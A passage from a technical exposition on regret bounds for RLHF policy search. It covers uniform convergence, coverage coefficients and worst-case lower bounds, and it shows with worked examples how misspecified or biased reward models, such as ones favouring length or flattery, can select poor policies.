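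t = √(log(2,000/0.05)/(2n)) = √(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023.

So with 95% confidence, every one of the thousand estimates is within 0.023 of the truth, and regret is at most 0.046. Adding up each policy's chance of a larger error doesn't require the errors to be independent, so all the policies can answer the same 10,000 prompts.

The number of policies has little effect on t, because it enters through a logarithm. For one policy, t would be 0.014, and for a million, 0.030. Halving t takes four times as many ratings.

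If people rate every policy's answers separately, a thousand policies need ten million ratings, which is one reason developers use reward models. But a reward model's scores average out to Ĵ(π), not J(π), so using them in the calculation bounds only the prompt-sampling error.

Most policy classes are infinite, and stochastic equicontinuity lets us extend an error bound from finitely many policies to the whole class. Suppose that a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 determines the policy, and that moving θ by some distance changes the estimate Ĵ and the true value J by at most that distance each. 500 grid points are enough to put every θ within 0.001 of one of them. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at the grid points by 0.0223. The error changes by at most 0.002 between any θ and its nearest grid point, so it is at most 0.0243 everywhere, and regret is at most 0.049. This is step 4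 of Newey's proof with specific numbers, which we can calculate because the limit on the slope is known.

### A much smaller bound near the best policy

The factor-two bound takes the largest error anywhere in Π, including at policies that no sensible search would return. A sharper bound compares errors only at π* and π̂. Write D = Ĵ − J for the error. Since Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*),

regret ≤ D(π̂) − D(π*).

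The bound depends only on the difference between the learned reward's error at π̂ and its error at π*. This difference is small if π̂ is close to π* and the error is similar at similar policies.

Now add two assumptions. Let d be the distance from π* to a policy π.

- The true value falls at least quadratically: J(π*) − J(π) ≥ c·d².
- The error changes at most linearly: |D(π) − D(π*)| ≤ A·d/√n.

At π̂, regret is at least c·d² and at most A·d/√n. Both can be true only if d ≤ A/(c√n), and substituting this distance into the upper limit gives

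regret ≤ A²/(c·n).

With A = c = 1 and n = 10,000, π̂ is within 0.01 of π* and regret is at most 0.0001. If the largest error in the class is 1/√n = 0.01, the factor-two bound for the same problem is 0.02, which is 200 times the first regret bound.

Newey and McFadden use the same kind of argument to show that estimators with non-smooth objectives converge at the rate 1/√n. Going from a bound on distance to a bound on regret takes only a small extra step. Their theorem assumes consistency, which also matters here because the two conditions often hold only in a neighbourhood of π*. In that case, another argument, such as the factor-two bound together with a unique best policy, must first show that π̂ lies in that neighbourhood.

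We can check the result exactly using J(θ) = −(θ − 0.2)² on [0, 1], as in the moving-spike example, but with the spike replaced by a small linear term, 0.01·(θ − 0.2). The maximiser moves from 0.2 to 0.205, so regret is 0.000025. The local bound is 0.0001, and the factor-two bound is 0.016.

The second assumption is a form of equicontinuity for the magnified error √n(Ĵ − J). It excludes any error that doesn't shrink with n. If an error that persists as n grows adds a linear term b·d, collecting more data won't reduce the bound below b²/c.

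Whether the true value falls quadratically depends on the problem. It usually does near a maximum inside the domain of a smooth function, because the slope there is zero. *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions* (2019) states a convergence theorem that allows other powers of d. With A = c = 1 and n = 10,000, the argument above gives the following bounds for some of these powers.

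| Fall in true value at distance d | Largest possible distance | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 0 |
| d² | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| d⁴ | 0.22 | 0.0022 |
| No assumption (factor-two bound, u = 0.01) | Unknown | 0.02 |

The linear case arises even when a policy only has to choose between two responses to a single prompt. Let d be the probability that it gives the worse one. The true value then falls by d times the reward gap between the responses. If the learned reward's error in the gap is smaller than the gap itself, the better response still scores higher, so an unrestricted search sets d to zero and loses nothing. When the true value has a flat peak, policies far from π* are almost as good as π*, so noise in the learned reward can easily carry the search to one of them, but little value is lost when it does.

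The linear bound on the error holds only with some probability, so the regret bound does too. The theorem in *Optimal Linear Discriminators* assumes a bound on the average size of the largest change in the error. Under that assumption, the probability in the quadratic case that the maximiser lies more than t times the typical distance away is at most proportional to 1/t.

### Bounding every policy through the reward parameters

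The bounds so far compare values policy by policy, and they depend on how large or how smooth Π is. Another uniform bound starts from the fit of the reward model and does not depend on the size of Π.

Suppose that people choose as Bradley and Terry assumed, and that the true reward belongs to the family that the developers fit, so that r* is r_η with η = η*. Let η̂ be the fitted parameters. Suppose also that the reward is L-Lipschitz in its parameters for every prompt and response:

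|r_η̂(x, y) − r_η*(x, y)| ≤ L·‖η̂ − η*‖.

For any policy, Ĵ(π) − J(π) is the average of r̂ − r* over that policy's responses, and an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. Therefore

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ L·‖η̂ − η*‖ for every π at once,

and regret is at most 2L·‖η̂ − η*‖. The right-hand side doesn't mention the policy, so Π could contain a thousand policies or all conceivable ones.

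For a linear reward, L is the length of the longest feature vector φ(x, y). If the comparisons identify the weights, the fitted weights converge by Newey and McFadden's theorem for concave objectives. The algebra above then implies that Ĵ converges to J uniformly over all policies, so equicontinuity can bound the loss in this setting. The regret from maximising Ĵ goes to zero however extensive the search is.

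Suppose a single feature ranges from −1 to 1 and has a true weight of 1. Each of 10,000 comparisons pits a response with feature value 0.5 against one with −0.5, and annotators prefer the 0.5 response 73% of the time. By the standard large-sample formula, the fitted weight has a standard error of 1/√(10,000 × 0.73 × 0.27), or about 0.023, so with 95% confidence it is within 0.044 of the true weight. Since L = 1, the learned value of every policy is then within 0.044 of its true value, and regret is at most 0.088. The bound also covers a policy that only gives responses with feature value 1, which the annotators never saw. The bound is very loose here, because any positive fitted weight ranks all the responses correctly, so a full search has zero regret.

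Best-of-N shows the strength of this result. At each prompt, the response with the highest score is worth at most 2L·‖η̂ − η*‖ less than the truly best of the N draws, whether N is 4 or 4 billion. Best-of-N has no prompt-sampling error to add. Reinforcement learning does, so for it the bound becomes

regret ≤ 2·sup over Π of |Ĵ_m − Ĵ| + 2L·‖η̂ − η*‖.

The size of the policy class matters again in the first term, but it still has no effect on the second.

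The assumptions are demanding. The true reward has to belong to the fitted family, and the weights have to converge in Euclidean distance, which counts errors in every direction equally. A good average fit on the comparisons doesn't guarantee this convergence, because the comparisons may contain little information about some directions. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units also changes the list of weights but leaves every score the same, so there is no single η* for the weights to converge to. The argument really requires the largest error in the reward, over all prompts and responses that a policy might produce, to go to zero. Convergence of the weights is a convenient way to prove this for a linear model with bounded features, but a large network needs a different proof.

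### Theorems about choosing whom to treat

Economists have proved factor-two regret theorems for a problem that closely resembles policy search. A government has data from an experiment, such as a trial of a job-training programme, and wants a rule for deciding who should get the treatment in future. A person's characteristics correspond to the prompt, the treatment to the response, and the later outcome to the reward.

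Kitagawa and Tetenov's empirical welfare maximisation estimates, for each rule in a class, what average welfare would be if everyone followed that rule, then chooses the rule with the highest estimate. The estimate uses only people whose actual treatment agrees with the rule, and it divides each outcome by the probability of that treatment, so a treated person who had a 20% chance of treatment counts five times. When those probabilities are known, the estimate is unbiased, and the same n outcomes can be used to evaluate every rule in the class. This avoids the ten million ratings that the thousand-policy example needed.

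Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Given a person's observed characteristics, the treatment is assigned independently of how well that person would do with or without it.
- Outcomes lie in an interval of length M.
- Everyone has a probability between κ and 1 − κ of receiving the treatment, for some κ > 0. This is called overlap.
- The class of rules has a finite VC dimension v.

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of people for whom the class contains a rule producing every possible pattern of treated and untreated. If a rule treats everyone whose weighted sum of k characteristics exceeds a cutoff, and we can choose the weights and the cutoff freely, then v = k + 1. Under these assumptions, average regret is at most

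C·(M/κ)·√(v/n),

where C is a universal constant. This holds at every sample size and for every distribution that satisfies the assumptions. Quadrupling the data halves the bound, and quadrupling the VC dimension doubles it.

No other method can improve on the rate in the worst case. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that for any way of turning data into a rule, some distribution makes average regret at least 0.03·M·√(v/n) when n is at least 16v. With M = 1, v = 10 and n = 10,000, this lower bound is about 0.0009.

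The VC dimension provides the connection with equicontinuity. Athey and Wager use the fact that relatively few rules can approximate a class with finite VC dimension (*Efficient Policy Learning*, 2017). The logarithm of the number needed to match every rule in the class on all but a fraction ε of people grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). This is far slower than the 1/ε² growth at which the covering test for a Donsker class starts to fail, so the magnified error is equicontinuous over the class.

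Some limit on complexity is essential. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) explains that if characteristics vary continuously and treatment effects can differ arbitrarily between similar people, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret ignores the data and assigns each person's treatment by coin toss. Restricting the class of rules avoids this, but Kitagawa and Tetenov then measure regret against the best rule in the class, which may itself be poor. Opocher also stresses that their bound applies to average regret over many hypothetical samples, so it is a guarantee about the method, not about the rule that one dataset produces.

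Regret can shrink faster than 1/√n if few people have a treatment effect near zero. Suppose the best possible rule belongs to the class, and the share of people whose treatment effect is smaller than t in absolute value is at most proportional to t^α. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that regret is then at most proportional to (v/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)). This bound is (v/n)^(2/3) for α = 1 and approaches v/n as α grows.

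The local argument explains the power of 2/3. If a rule treats everyone above a cutoff, moving the cutoff by δ from its best position changes the treatment of a share of people proportional to δ. The treatment effects on these people are no larger than roughly δ, so welfare falls by about δ². The error changes by about √(δ/n), as it did for Wellner's interval. The two balance at δ = n^(−1/3), where the welfare loss is n^(−2/3).

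Athey and Wager extend the theory to data with unknown treatment probabilities. They estimate those probabilities and a model that predicts outcomes, using separate parts of the data to avoid overfitting. They then score each person with the model's prediction plus a correction, which is the gap between the actual and predicted outcomes divided by the estimated probability. Statisticians call this score doubly robust. Its bias depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates. If both errors are about 0.1, the bias is about 0.01, which is 1/√n when n is 10,000.

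The resulting regret is again of order √(v/n), and v may grow with the sample size, as long as it grows more slowly than √n. But the result is asymptotic, so it holds only from some sample size onwards, and that size depends on features of the problem that an analyst may not know.

The VC dimension is defined only for policies that choose between two actions, but a language model chooses among far more than two responses. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) handles several actions by counting how many policies it takes to approximate the policy class, and it recovers the √(v/n) rate when there are two actions.

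These theorems don't transfer directly to RLHF. Kitagawa and Tetenov work with the outcomes themselves, and Athey and Wager correct a predictive model with actual outcomes. Standard RLHF uses the reward model's prediction for each new response without correcting it. Kitagawa and Tetenov show why this matters by comparing their method, empirical welfare maximisation, with fitting a linear regression to the outcomes and treating everyone with a positive predicted benefit. The regression-based rule belongs to the same class of linear rules, but if the regression has the wrong form, the rule's welfare needn't approach the best in the class, even with unlimited data. Empirical welfare maximisation does approach it, because it doesn't rely on the regression.

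One advantage of RLHF is that developers can compute the exact probability of each response under π_ref. But overlap requires that none of these probabilities be close to zero, and a particular long answer may have a probability of one in many billions. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, point out that a method that maximises estimated value needs overlap for every policy in the class, because it has to evaluate all of them accurately.

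Overlap can fail completely even when there are only two options. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) studied a scoring system in Dane County, Wisconsin, that advises judges on whether to release people before trial. They had 1,891 cases, but the system follows a fixed formula, so for each case any other recommendation had probability zero. The inverse of that probability is undefined, and ten times as many cases under the same formula wouldn't have helped.

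## Why can an accurate reward model still select a bad policy?

A reward model can be accurate on average over the responses that annotators compared and still be badly wrong about the response that a search returns. The bounds in the previous section ruled this out by assuming either a small error at every policy in the class or fitted weights close to the true ones in every direction, but comparison data alone do not guarantee either condition.

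To separate this problem from the limit error, we assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward belongs to the family of reward functions the developers fit.

### What the comparisons guarantee

Zhu and colleagues prove a convergence result for a linear reward η·φ(x, y) with d features. Let vᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i. The distance between the fitted weights η̂ and the true weights η* is

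‖η̂ − η*‖_D = √((1/n) Σᵢ ((η̂ − η*)·vᵢ)²),

which is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the n compared pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖η̂ − η*‖_D ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

With 4,096 features, a million comparisons and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.064. The constant C doesn't depend on n or d, but it grows with the largest possible reward gap g, roughly in proportion to 2 + e^g + e^(−g). This expression is 4 when gaps are close to zero and about 150 when they can reach 5. C grows because when annotators almost always pick the same response, their choices carry little information about how much better it is.

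The proof works like that of the local regret bound, with the log-likelihood in place of the policy's value. The expected log-likelihood falls at least quadratically with the distance from η*, while noise in the comparisons grows only linearly.

The result does not guarantee that the reward model is accurate in directions in which the compared responses barely differ. If only one comparison in a million involves some feature, an error of 10 in that feature's weight adds just 0.01 to the distance, but a search may still choose a response because it has that feature.

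### One comparison that decides the choice

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and four responses in which an accurate reward model selects a bad policy. Two features affect the reward, with true weights −1 and 0.1. A third feature is zero for every response, and its weight only makes the weights sum to zero. Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ in the remaining one.

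| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward if a₂ beats a₃ (large n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Responses a₁ and a₂ share the first feature, so it cancels when annotators compare them. Only the single comparison between a₂ and a₃ gives information about that feature's weight. Response a₃ is better, but annotators prefer a₂ with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When they do, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the fitting procedure allows, which is about 1.36 under Zhu and colleagues' limit on the size of the weights. The search then returns a₁ instead of a₄ and loses 1 point of true reward.

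Zhu and colleagues multiply the 27% (rounded down to 26%) by 50%, a cautious estimate of the chance that the second weight is estimated well, and conclude that expected regret is at least 0.1. Their theorem covers every n above 1, although they write out the proof only for n above 500. As n grows, the chance of estimating the second weight well rises towards 100%, so expected regret approaches 0.27.

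The learned reward appears very accurate on the comparisons throughout. At n = 10,000, the first weight is off by 2.36, but this error affects one comparison in 10,000 and adds 0.024 to the distance. A typical error in the second weight brings the distance to about 0.03.

The theorem is compatible with the consistency of maximum likelihood because consistency concerns a fixed comparison design, while the proof changes the design with n. The responses and the true reward stay fixed, but the share of comparisons between a₂ and a₃ is 1/n. The theorem's wording suggests a single fixed problem, since it describes a four-response problem "and a sampling distribution such that for any n > 1" regret stays high. If a₂ and a₃ always received 1% of the comparisons, 10,000 comparisons would include 100 between them, and the chance that a₂ won at least half of those would be below one in 100,000. Regret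 would go to zero as n grew.

The theorem implies that, however large n is, some comparison design leaves expected regret above 0.1, so a bound that depends only on n and the number of features can't guarantee lower regret for every design. A developer with one dataset can't tell from n alone whether some important pair appears in it only once.

Stochastic equicontinuity holds in this example. Every feature difference has length 1, so the average log-likelihood L_n satisfies Newey's Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1. L_n also converges uniformly, but its limit is flat in the first weight. Identification fails because the comparisons no longer determine that weight in the limit.

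More responses make matters worse. Suppose there were ten bad responses like a₂, each with its own feature and each compared once with a₃. The chance that at least one of them won its only comparison would be 96%, and the search would then pick a winner. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the general pattern: an option with very few samples can come out on top by chance, even when the data contain abundant samples of a better one. (Zhu and colleagues show that a pessimistic version of the estimator, which marks down poorly compared responses, has regret of order 1/√n in the four-response problem.)

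### From average error to a policy's value

A similar bound holds for reward models of any form, including neural networks. It starts from the reward model's average error on the reference policy's responses.

The convention that rewards average zero under π_ref now has to hold at each prompt separately, so we subtract from each of r̂ and r* its average under π_ref at that prompt. This is harmless because a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best KL-penalised policy, as *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out. Let e(x, y) be the difference r̂ − r* after this subtraction, and let ε² be the average of e² over responses from π_ref.

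For a policy π, the error in its value is the average of e over π's responses. We can rewrite it as an average over π_ref's responses by weighting each one by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x):

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E_π[e] = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·e].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Hence

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²])·√(E_ref[e²]) = √(C(π)·ε²).

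Here C(π) is the coverage coefficient, the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over π's responses. It also equals the average of the squared ratio over π_ref's responses. C(π) is 1 for π_ref. For a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, it is one divided by that response's probability under π_ref. If π gives any response that π_ref never gives, the ratio is undefined, C(π) is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

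Tang and colleagues prove the same inequality but also allow the distribution of prompts to change. Suppose 1% of the prompts in the comparison data are medical, but 25% of users' prompts are. Their factor for prompts is then √(0.25²/0.01 + 0.75²/0.99), or about 2.6, so the bound is 2.6 times as large even if the policy hasn't changed.

Applying the coverage bound to the two policies that matter for regret gives

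regret ≤ √(C(π*)·ε²) + √(C(π̂)·ε²).

The first term is fixed once the developers have chosen π_ref and fitted the reward. The second depends on which policy the search selects, which nobody knows beforehand, so guarantees for plain maximisation usually depend on the worst coverage of any policy in the class, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains. A KL penalty can cap this coverage, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses that fact to prove that plain maximisation works for the penalised objective.

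### A response with probability 0.0001

Suppose π_ref gives one bad response to a prompt with probability 0.0001. That response has a true reward of −0.5 and a learned reward of 0.5, so the error is 1. Every other response has a true and a learned reward of 0. (Centring would shift these numbers by less than 0.0001.) The mean squared error is 0.0001 × 1² = 0.0001, and its root is 0.01.

By the usual standard this is an excellent reward model. Someone who checked it on 1,000 answers from π_ref would have a 90% chance of never seeing the bad response and so measuring an error of zero. But a policy that always gives the bad response has C(π) = 10,000, so the bound on its error is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. Its actual error is also 1, so the bound can't be improved here.

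Best-of-N sampling finds the response as soon as it turns up among the N draws. If ties between the other responses are broken at random, the results are:

| N | Coverage coefficient | Bound on the error | Score inflation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 1.97 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 3,996 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.316 |
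| 60,000 | 9,950 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.499 |

The reward model is the same in every row, with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 under π_ref, but regret rises ten-thousandfold across the rows. The largest N in the table is the number of responses that Gao and colleagues drew per prompt.

A KL-penalised policy can also select the bad response, because it weights each reference probability by exp(r̂/τ). It gives that response 1.5% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 69% of the time at τ = 0.05. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a small prediction error under the reference distribution doesn't by itself control the value of the resulting policy, because the exponential can amplify mild errors where the reward is large.

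Higuchi and colleagues study a remedy in a simplified model, where the reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input and a two-layer network has to learn it. They weight each training example by the exponential of its observed reward, so that the network fits best on the responses the policy will favour. Lowering the policy's temperature concentrates it on better responses, but also makes the weights more extreme and the fit noisier. A more practical version takes the weights from an earlier, imperfect reward model, which adds factors to the bound that amplify the errors and leave fewer safe temperatures. Both versions need data that already contain high-reward responses, because weighting cannot supply missing ones.

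### No algorithm can do much better

Could a cleverer search avoid the factor C(π)? Huang and colleagues show that it can't in the worst case. Suppose an algorithm knows π_ref, the learned reward and its mean squared error ε², and may compute for as long as it likes. For any coverage level C* from 16 up to the largest possible, there are a true reward and a learned reward with that mean squared error, and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most C*, such that the algorithm's true value falls short of the comparison policy's by at least

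¼·√(C*·ε²).

For the proof, suppose the learned reward is zero everywhere, so it can't be used to rank policies. The algorithm must still return some policy π̂, and there are two cases.

- If π̂ has a coverage coefficient above C*/8, Huang and colleagues choose a true reward under which moving so far from π_ref was a mistake, and π_ref itself is better.
- If π̂ has a lower coefficient, they choose a true reward under which a more distant policy is better.

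In both cases, the hidden reward differences are proportional to the gap between the two policies' probabilities, divided by π_ref. This puts the largest errors on rare responses, where they add least to ε² for a given loss of value. It is also the pattern for which Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality.

With ε = 0.01 and C* = 10,000, the guaranteed shortfall is 0.25. Even a cautious algorithm can't avoid this, because it gives up reward when the distant policy is better. Huang and colleagues' algorithm matches this lower bound up to a constant factor.

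The result concerns the worst true reward consistent with a given ε², and real errors may be less harmful. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, also distinguishes worst-case from actual errors, for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. A coverage ratio is the smallest number by which average training error must be multiplied to bound average deployment error for every possible pattern of errors, but a restricted family of models may rule out the worst patterns.

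### Over all policies, every response counts

If Π contains every possible policy, the coverage bound is useless because some policies have very large or infinite coverage coefficients. What would uniform convergence of Ĵ to J require?

With a single prompt, the answer is immediate. A policy's error is an average of e over responses, so it can't exceed the largest |e|, and the policy that always gives the response with the largest |e| attains it. With many prompts,

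sup over Π of |Ĵ − J| ≤ E_x[max over y of |e(x, y)|] ≤ 2·sup over Π of |Ĵ − J|.

The first inequality follows in the same way. For the second, one policy can give the most overrated response to each prompt, and another the most underrated. After centring, e averages to zero under π_ref at each prompt, so neither policy's errors can cancel between prompts. The largest |e| at a prompt is at most the sum of the two policies' absolute errors there.

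Uniform convergence over all policies is therefore equivalent to convergence of the worst error at each prompt, averaged over prompts. For any prompt that users send with positive probability, the learned reward has to become accurate at every response, however unlikely under π_ref, so a low average error isn't enough.

Newey's theorem shows which assumption breaks. Uniform convergence needs pointwise convergence and stochastic equicontinuity, and the second is easy to satisfy here. If no learned reward exceeds M in absolute value, then

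|Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π′)| ≤ M·E_x[Σ_y |π(y|x) − π′(y|x)|],

which is a Lipschitz condition in the distance between the policies' probabilities. Ĵ satisfies it with the same constant M for every dataset, including one that contains no information at all.

Pointwise convergence fails here. Let z be a response that the annotators never see and whose reward nothing else in the data determines. "Always give z" is a single policy, fixed in advance. Its learned value is r̂(z), and more comparisons of other responses won't bring r̂(z) any closer to r*(z). Suwandi makes the equivalent observation that even a learned predictor with no excess training loss is unconstrained in situations that don't appear in the training data.

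Equicontinuity doesn't ensure that accuracy on well-covered policies extends to poorly covered ones. Suppose a policy gives z with probability q and otherwise behaves like π_ref. If the error at z is 1, the error in the policy's value is about q. Policies with q = 0.01 and q = 0.02 have nearly the same error, as equicontinuity requires, but the error still grows from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1. Equicontinuity rules out sudden jumps in error between neighbouring policies, but it allows the error to build up gradually as the search moves away from the data.

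If z has a small positive probability under π_ref, pointwise convergence may hold in the limit and still be irrelevant in practice. For example, a million comparisons contain two million responses, so if z has a probability of one in a billion, the chance that it appears even once is 0.2%.

A reward family can help if it relates the rewards of unseen responses to those of seen ones. In the earlier one-feature example, a policy that only gives responses with feature value 1 has an infinite coverage coefficient, but its learned value was accurate because the same weight determines all the rewards. For linear rewards, the data need to cover directions in feature space rather than individual responses. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, a₄ never appears in a comparison, but it differs from a₃ in exactly the way a₁ differs from a₂, so its reward relative to a₃ is known almost perfectly.

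Neural networks also generalise to unseen responses, but the theoretical guarantees on how well they do so are much weaker. Zhu and colleagues extend their convergence bound to rewards that are nonlinear in the weights, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove it.

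## What if the reward model would be wrong even with unlimited data?

The limit error was zero in the four-response problem. But if either the Bradley–Terry assumption or the assumption about the reward family fails, the limit reward r̄ can be wrong even about responses that annotators compare very often.

### What a misspecified fit converges to

A statistical model is misspecified if no parameter value reproduces the process that generated the data. Maximum likelihood can still converge, because none of the four conditions in Newey and McFadden's consistency theorem requires a correct model. One condition is that the limiting objective function has a unique maximum, and econometricians call the parameter value at that maximum the pseudo-true parameter.

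Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what this means for Bradley–Terry. Let p be the actual probability that people choose one response over another, and p_r the probability that a reward function r predicts. With unlimited data, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising

the average of KL(p ‖ p_r) over the compared pairs,

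where KL(p ‖ p_r) is the divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities and is zero when they agree. Each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators compare it. A misspecified reward model therefore converges to a compromise, and a different choice of pairs gives a different compromise.

With policy search, the factor-two bound still applies, but the part due to the limit error, 2·sup |J̄ − J|, doesn't depend on n or m. If Ĵ_m converges uniformly to J̄, a single policy π̄ maximises J̄, and the compactness and continuity conditions hold, then π̂ converges to π̄, the best policy for the wrong objective, and regret converges to J(π*) − J(π̄).

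### A reward based on length alone

Let ℓ be the length of a response in hundreds of words, and suppose that the true reward is

r*(ℓ) = 7/6 − (ℓ − 4)²/4.

Quality rises with length up to 400 words and then falls. The constant makes the average reward zero under a reference policy that produces responses of 100, 200 and 300 words equally often. Annotators compare 100-word responses with 200-word ones half the time, and 200-word responses with 300-word ones the other half. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The developers' only mistake is to fit a reward proportional to length, η·ℓ.

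The longer response wins 77.7% of the first kind of comparison and 67.9% of the second. The lengths differ by 100 words in both kinds, so the fitted model must predict the same percentage for each. The best fit is the average, 72.8%, which corresponds to a limit weight η̄ of 0.986. This looks like a good reward model, since it ranks every compared pair correctly and its predictions are off by only five percentage points.

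| Length in words | True reward | Limit reward | Regret if no longer response is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.08 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 400 | 1.17 | 1.97 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 3.94 | 1 |
| 800 | −2.83 | 5.91 | 4 |
| 1,000 | −7.83 | 7.89 | 9 |

A search over lengths from 100 to 1,000 words returns 1,000. Regret is 9, and the limit reward overstates the policy's value by 15.7.

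Equicontinuity holds exactly here. The log-likelihood L_n satisfies Newey's Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1, because every compared pair differs by one unit of length. The learned value of a policy that always writes ℓ hundred words is linear in ℓ with slope η̂, so it satisfies the condition too. After 10,000 comparisons, we can be 95% confident that the learned reward is within 0.36 of the limit reward at every length.

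More data makes this search slightly worse. With a single comparison, the shorter response has a 27% chance of winning. If it does, the fitted weight is negative and the search returns 100 words, where the regret is only 2.25. Expected regret is 7.17 with one comparison, 8.66 with 11, and 9.00 with 101 or more.

The choice of pairs matters more than their number. If annotators compared only 500 words with 600, the limit weight would be −0.75 and the search would return 100 words. If they compared that pair and the 200–300 pair equally often, the limit weight would be zero and every length would get the same score.

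### Where limit error comes from

In the length example, the reward model is missing a feature. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as compression, in which a single score can't represent everything people care about and often captures a superficial trait, such as verbosity, that tends to accompany quality.

Annotators can also share a systematic mistake. Suppose they all give a familiar format a fixed bonus b that it doesn't deserve. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that their choices can then follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with the bonus included in the reward. The limit reward is r* + b. Its predictions match the annotators' choices exactly, so no test against those choices can detect the error.

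Pairs that developers generate artificially can have a similar flaw. Pukdee and colleagues show that if one generator supplies the winning responses and another independently supplies the losing ones, the limit reward for a response is the logarithm of the winning generator's probability of producing it divided by the losing generator's. If the two generators differ only in that the winning one uses bullet points 60% of the time and the losing one 30%, using bullet points raises the reward by about 1.25, whether or not anyone likes them.

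Disagreement between users causes limit error because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose three quarters of users prefer a flattering answer to a plain one by 1 point, and the rest prefer the plain answer by 4 points. On average, the flattering answer is worth 0.25 points less. But it wins 55% of comparisons, so the limit reward scores it 0.21 points higher.

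Finally, annotators notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward gap multiplied by an attention factor that varies between pairs. Take three responses A, B and C with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because C's flaws are obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair. Yet if annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the limit rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so a search returns B. If they never compared B with C, the limit rewards would be about 0.4, 0 and 0, and a search would return A.

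The reward model in this example already has a separate score for each response, so a larger network wouldn't help. Xing also proves that we can't tell from choices alone whether annotators clearly see a small reward gap or mostly miss a large one.

### Biases in existing reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models for biases towards length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each bias, they took 100 queries and used a language model to produce two versions of an answer to each, as similar as possible except that one had more of the feature. Three people judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon and vagueness. With only 100 pairs per bias, the rates for individual biases are imprecise.

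The training data partly explain this. When only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators picked that response 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. More data from the same source would reproduce these percentages more precisely. But the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's preferences on the test pairs, so the models amplified the pattern.

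In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

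To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems and compared wrong answers with two sets of correct ones, a short set averaging 171 words and a long set averaging 477. The oldest reward model favoured the long correct answers. Several newer models, trained on data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, penalised the long correct answers, sometimes so heavily that they scored them below concise wrong ones.

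These experiments measure the total error in the learned reward, because nobody can fit a model to unlimited data. Random estimation error alone probably doesn't explain the results, since it should sometimes favour hedging, and all five of Fein and colleagues' models disfavoured it. But the models aren't independent evidence, because three of those five share a training pipeline and all four of Bharadwaj and colleagues' models share a dataset.

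Xing tested whether any set of scores could explain people's choices, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often A beats B and B beats C determines how often A should beat C, and departures from this produce cycles in the log-odds. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. Pooling different prompts and voters can also create cycles, so the test rejects a single score per model but doesn't show that attention is the reason.

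The misfit was tiny, roughly 0.001 bits per comparison after correcting for noise, but a small misfit doesn't guarantee low regret under optimisation. The length-only reward loses just 0.009 bits per comparison on the pairs annotators saw, and its regret is 9.

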